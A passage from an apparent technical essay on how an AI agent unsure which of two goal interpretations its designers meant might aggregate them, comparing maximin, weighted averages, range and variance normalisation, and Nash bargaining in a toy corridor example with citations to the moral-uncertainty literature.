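Suppose a programmer records B's score as 1 plus the fraction of the day that the agent spends one step from the right end. On menu 1, the right end is now worth 1 under both interpretations, and the compromise is worth 0.4 under A and 1.4 under B. Menu-by-menu maximin therefore takes the right end. On menu 2, standing one step away is worth 0 under A and 2 under B, so maximin still takes the compromise. Maximin now makes the same choices as an agent that follows A, and averages 0.7 under A and 1.2 under B.

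It also endorses itself. Its worst average the night before is 0.7, against 0.5 for the equal-weight rule. With the original numbers, it lost 0.4 to 0.5. No rule averages more than 0.7 by A, so no rule can beat it. The goal-preservation proofs work again because A's score is now the lowest, or tied for lowest, for every option. The change doesn't affect the equal-weight rule's ranking because it raises every option's average by 0.5.

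If B's original scores are tripled, the compromise averages 0.8 across the interpretations and beats the right end's 0.5 on menu 1. On menu 2, standing one step away averages 1.5 and beats the compromise. An equal-weight agent therefore behaves as if it followed B. Tripling B's scores has the same effect as lowering the weight on A from 0.5 to 0.25. Any multiplier between 2/3 and 1.5 would not have changed the agent's choices.

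Maximin still takes the compromise on each menu, but an agent that applies maximin to whole rules now prefers following A. Following A averages 0.7 by A's scoring and 0.6 by B's, so its worst average is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for taking the all-day option on both menus. Because B is now less often the worst case, the larger numbers for B push maximin towards A, even though they pull the weighted average towards B.

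The third change is to count B twice. An agent might list "one step from the right end" and "three steps from the left end" as separate interpretations, although both mean place 4 in this corridor, and give each a third of the weight. The right end is then worth 1/3 on menu 1, so the agent takes the compromise. On menu 2, standing one step away is worth 2/3, so it does that, following B again. Maximin's choice doesn't change, because repeating a number doesn't change the lowest one.

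| Change | Menu-by-menu maximin | Equal-weight rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | compromise on both menus | all-day option on both menus |
| Add 1 to B's scores | behaves like A | unchanged |
| Multiply B's scores by 3 | unchanged | behaves like B |
| List B twice | unchanged | behaves like B |

Dividing B's existing weight between its copies partly solves the duplication problem. An agent can do this if its weights are credences, but not if it gives every item on a list the same weight. Following the most probable interpretation has the opposite problem, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) note for moral theories in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. If B has a weight of 0.6 and the agent splits it into two copies with 0.3 each, the agent follows A, which has 0.4.

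Near-copies of an interpretation are harder to handle than exact copies. In a six-place corridor, "three steps from the left end" is place 4 and "one step from the right end" is place 5, so the agent can't always treat the two descriptions as one interpretation.

### Where to put the zero

Machine-learning researchers have encountered the zero-point problem in practice. A reward model is a program that scores a chatbot's responses, and developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of responses. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) explains that this training depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding any constant to all of a model's scores for one prompt therefore leaves its fit to the data unchanged. If several models' scores are shifted by different constants, taking the lowest score among them is meaningless. The paper adds a small penalty that pushes the sum of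 each pair's scores towards zero.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also takes the worst of several reward estimates. It sets the zero point at the average reward of the responses the data-generating system would give to the same prompt.

In the corridor, each menu is a pair, so the agent can centre the scores by subtracting the pair's average under each interpretation. On menu 1, the right end then scores +0.3 by A and −0.2 by B, and the compromise scores −0.3 and +0.2. The right end's worst score, −0.2, is now higher than the compromise's, −0.3, so maximin chooses the right end. Menu 2 is the mirror image, so maximin takes the all-day option on both menus, as the equal-weight rule does. The two rules agree whenever two interpretations rank a pair of options in opposite orders, because after centring, both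 rules choose the option that scores higher under the interpretation with the larger gap between its scores.

A more common proposal, which Jessica Taylor relied on in her reply about mistaken utility functions, is to score the status quo at zero under every interpretation. If the agent can always stay with the status quo, maximin will then never choose an option that any interpretation ranks below the status quo. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists a similar comparison with baseline features as one way to plan cautiously when the reward is uncertain.

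The agent still has to decide what the status quo is. The table shows the worst average, as assessed the night before, for applying maximin to each menu separately and for taking the all-day option on both menus.

| What scores zero | What maximin does | Maximin's worst average | All-day option on both menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idling at the left end | compromise on both menus | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| The compromise | compromise on both menus | 0 | 0.1 |
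| Right end all day | behaves like A | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| One step away all day | behaves like B | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| The average of each menu | all-day option on both menus | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Maximin rejects itself in the first two rows and endorses itself in the other three. The third row also gives the arbitrary-looking "+1" a meaning. Making the right end the status quo subtracts 1 from all of A's scores and leaves B's unchanged, which affects maximin's choices exactly as adding 1 to B's scores did.

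There is a case for each of these baselines. Idling is what a switched-off machine does. An agent that has stood at the right end every day until now might reasonably treat standing there as normal. It could also measure every outcome against what its present rule would do, but then maximin would approve a rewrite only if every interpretation gained from it. That is almost the unanimity rule, and it favours the installed rule in the same way.

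### Putting the interpretations on one scale

The scale of a reward function is arbitrary for a similar reason. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) points out that an observer can infer a reward function from someone's behaviour, but can't tell it from one with every reward doubled. When several people's reward functions are added up, doubling one person's rewards may therefore change the resulting policy, even though no behaviour could reveal the doubling.

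Anyone who averages preferences has to choose a scale. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder by a list of weights, rescales each list so that the squares of the weights add up to 1, and averages the lists. It notes that the weights themselves could be made to add up to 1 instead. Someone who cares equally about two criteria would then contribute 0.5 to each, rather than about 0.71, while someone who cares about only one would contribute 1 under either method.

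Ted Lockhart proposed a convention for moral theories that treats the best options in a decision as equally good under every theory and the worst as equally bad. On menu 1, this range normalisation gives the right end a score of 1 and the compromise a score of 0 under A, and the reverse under B. An agent that gives A and B equal weight has no preference between the two options, and the same happens on menu 2. If the weight on A is even slightly above 0.5, the agent follows A on both menus, so it has in effect gone back to following the most probable interpretation.

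Switching to another measure of spread wouldn't help. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, call a method narrow if it rescales the theories separately for each decision. With only two options, rescaling preserves only which option each theory ranks higher, so every narrow method gives the same answer.

Narrow methods can produce cycles. Suppose an agent using such a method has credence 0.4 in a theory that ranks three options R, Q, P from best to worst, 0.3 in one that ranks them P, R, Q, and 0.3 in one that ranks them Q, P, R. Offered two options at a time, it prefers R to Q, Q to P, and P to R.

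Their broad methods equalise the expected spread across all the menus the agent might face. A's scores have a range of 0.6 on menu 1 and 0.4 on menu 2, and B's ranges are the reverse, so both average 0.5. A's variances (mean squared distances from the average) are 0.09 and 0.04, and B's are again the reverse, so both average 0.065. Under either method, A and B keep their original exchange rate, and the equal-weight agent takes the all-day option on both menus. Tripling B's scores no longer matters, because the normalisation divides them by 3.

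### Why variance, and over which menus

MacAskill and colleagues want theories with equal credence to influence the agent's decisions equally. They object to range normalisation because it depends only on the extremes. In one example, Sophie has 1 per cent credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. If the two theories have the same range, lying is as bad under the first as ten billion lives of agony are under the second, so she mustn't lie.

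Their first argument for variance is geometric. A theory's scores for n options can be treated as the coordinates of a point. A theory that scores all the options equally has no influence on the decision, and the points for such theories form a line. A theory's influence is its point's distance from that line. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance is proportional to the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), so theories with equal influence have equal variance. If distance instead means the largest difference in any one coordinate, the argument supports range rather than variance.

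The second argument is based on the idea of voting power. Suppose an agent adds a tiny amount of credence to one theory without knowing how the rest of its credence is divided. If equal say means an equal chance of changing the decision, the theories should have the same average difference between pairs of options. If equal say also depends on how much the change is worth by the theory's own standard, they should have the same variance. MacAskill and colleagues find the second definition more natural and tentatively conclude that equalizing variance is the best of these methods.

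Someone could object that fairness applies to people, so outvoting a theory doesn't wrong it. MacAskill and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether giving theories an equal say shows how they really compare. The objection seems stronger for A and B, because if the designers meant A, giving B an equal say only makes the agent worse at doing what they wanted. However, the agent may have no other way to set a scale.

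The broad methods' verdicts also depend on a forecast of how often each menu will come up. With only the two corridor menus, the verdict is the same however likely each menu is, provided both are possible. But suppose the agent gets a third menu on half of all days, and menus 1 and 2 share the other half equally. On the third menu, the agent can stand at the right end all day or idle at the left end. B is indifferent between these options, so its expected range falls to 0.25, while A's rises to 0.75. Equalising the ranges triples B's scores relative to A's, and the agent follows B on menus 1 and 2. Variance normalisation is equivalent to giving A a weight of about 0.31, so the agent again follows B on those menus.

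If the third menu came up on 22 per cent of days, the methods would lead to different choices. Equalising the ranges would give A a weight of 0.39, so the agent would follow B. Equalising the variances would give A a weight of about 0.41, so the agent would take the all-day option on both contested menus.

It is strange that a menu on which the same option is best under every interpretation should affect what the agent does elsewhere. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread without any option that an alternative beats under one interpretation and at least matches under the others. This excludes idling, so the third menu drops out and A and B are equal again. The repair wouldn't work if idling were worth 0.1 under B. Both options would then count, and equalising the ranges would give A a weight of about 0.29.

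In both versions, the agent gives B more influence because B has less at stake on most days. An agent that had been using menu-by-menu maximin would lower A's average on menus 1 and 2 from 0.4 to 0.2. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) objects to variance normalisation on similar grounds, because it can leave one party worse off than they would be without the compromise.

MacAskill and colleagues set the scale using the probabilities the agent assigned to menus before it had any evidence, so that the scale won't shift as the agent learns. An agent that updated the scale could make a choice that it knew it would regret on the new scale. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) instead averages the variance over the states an agent visits under its current policy. A rewrite that changes which states the agent visits would also change the scale used to judge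 the rewrite.

Stuart Armstrong worked on the problem with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, and reports in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that no method was better than the others in every respect. He normalises over complete policies instead of single options, and finds that normalising by range, which he calls the "dumbest" method, has the best formal properties. Adding a copy of a policy doesn't change the range but can change the variance.

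Irrelevant details can change the variance too. If menu 1 comes in two versions that differ only in ink colour, an agent that plans for each version separately has more policies to consider. Variance normalisation would then move the weight on A from 0.5 to about 0.53. That isn't enough to change a choice in the corridor, but ink colour shouldn't have any effect.

### Bargaining without a common scale

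Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat moral theories as parties to a negotiation. They use the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the option with the highest product of gains over a disagreement point, the result if the parties fail to agree. Let the disagreement point give A a score of a and B a score of b, and let w be the weight on A. The agent then picks the rule R with the highest value of

(A(R) − a)ʷ · (B(R) − b)¹⁻ʷ.

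None of the three changes affects this choice. Adding 1 to B's scores also adds 1 to b, so the gains stay the same. Tripling B's scores multiplies every rule's product by the same number. If the agent divides B's weight between two copies, the product of their two powers equals B's original power.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) notes that people usually want a method to ignore scale because they think comparisons between parties are impossible, whereas a utilitarian sum assumes they are possible. The Nash solution needs no common scale, but it does need a disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties reach no agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no obvious fact about what that would be for theories inside one agent. They consider several candidates, including the lowest score available to each theory, a lottery in which each theory gets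 its favourite option with probability equal to its credence, and doing nothing.

Suppose the weights are equal, so that the corridor agent can simply multiply the gains. The night before, it then picks the equal-weight rule whether it measures gains from the lowest average, from idling or from the lottery. The lowest average in the original table is 0.2 under each interpretation. Measured from there, the equal-weight rule gets 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, maximin gets 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and following A or B gets zero. If the agent would otherwise idle, the products are 0.25 for the equal-weight rule, 0.16 for maximin and 0.14 for following A or B. The lottery averages 0.45 under each interpretation, and only the equal-weight rule improves on that under both. But if the agent would otherwise go on following A, it keeps following A, because nothing can improve on A's 0.7.

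An agent that bargains separately on each menu does worse. If the disagreement point is the lowest available scores, the right end on menu 1 gains 0.6 for A and nothing for B, and the compromise gains nothing for A and 0.4 for B, so the product of the gains is zero for both. A coin toss between them gains 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that a fair coin is the best choice here. The same applies to menu 2, so the agent averages 0.45 by each interpretation. Judged the night before by the same bargaining standard, the equal-weight rule scores higher, with a product of 0.09 against 0.0625, so menu-by-menu bargaining undermines itself just as menu-by-menu maximin does.

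Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the same problem with the example of Jenny, who has to make two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. One of her moral theories puts most weight on the donation, and the other on the killing. If she treats the choices separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. If she treats them as one decision, the solution is to let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which follows each theory on the choice it gives more weight. They find this troubling because nobody can plan for everything at once, and no smaller grouping of choices has a special claim to be correct.

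The disagreement point can also change by accident. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) mentions that people often apply the Nash product to scores of at least 1, because multiplying many small numbers gives a tiny result. Suppose the agent can't randomise and idling is the disagreement point. On menu 1, the right end has a product of 1 × 0 = 0 and the compromise has 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If a programmer adds 1 to all the scores and multiplies them without subtracting the new disagreement point, the products become 2 × 1 = 2 and 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96, so the agent takes the right end instead of the compromise.

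In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred at least one version of the normalised weighted average, partly because of the problem of dividing up decisions. In the published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they considered it an open question which approach is better.

### Which features can carry a reason

Some of these features don't describe anything in the corridor or in what the designers wanted. The names of the interpretations, the zero point and unit of B's scores, and the number of times B appears on a list could change without altering what the agent does to the world or how A and B rank the results. If a judge's verdict depends on one of these features, the agent needs a separate argument for the value it uses. That argument might appeal to equal say or to a particular status quo, and the agent can then examine it like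 any other claim.

A judge that ignores all these features can still be a bad one, since an agent following some absurd interpretation would ignore them too.

The original numbers aren't privileged either, since measuring A and B in the same unit of time doesn't determine how much an hour under one counts relative to an hour under the other. The designers could decide this by saying how much time at the right end they would give up, if A is correct, to gain an hour one step away if B is correct. That would be a value judgement, and they could have reasons for it.

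Other features of the description are facts about the agent's situation. Maximin's verdict on itself reverses depending on whether the agent commits before or after the menu arrives, and an agent that can rewrite itself only in the morning is in a different position from one that can do it the night before. Which menus the agent will face is also a matter of fact, so evidence can support one forecast over another. The agent can use a forecast to estimate how often a rule will do well by A or by B, which is plainly relevant. Under broad normalisation, the forecast also sets the exchange rate between A and B, but that use needs the further premise that interpretations should have equal influence.

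The list of replacement rules depends partly on what the agent can do and partly on how the problem is described. Whether the agent can randomise affects what it can achieve. Adding worse versions of a rule to the list does not, but it still changed the winner of the Borda count.

The status quo is harder to classify. There is a fact about what would happen if the agent did nothing, and people who have planned around that outcome may have good reason to want it protected. But "nothing" could mean idling, continuing yesterday's routine or leaving the current rule in place, and the maximin choice depends on which is meant. To pick one of these meanings, the agent would first have to know whose plans it was protecting.
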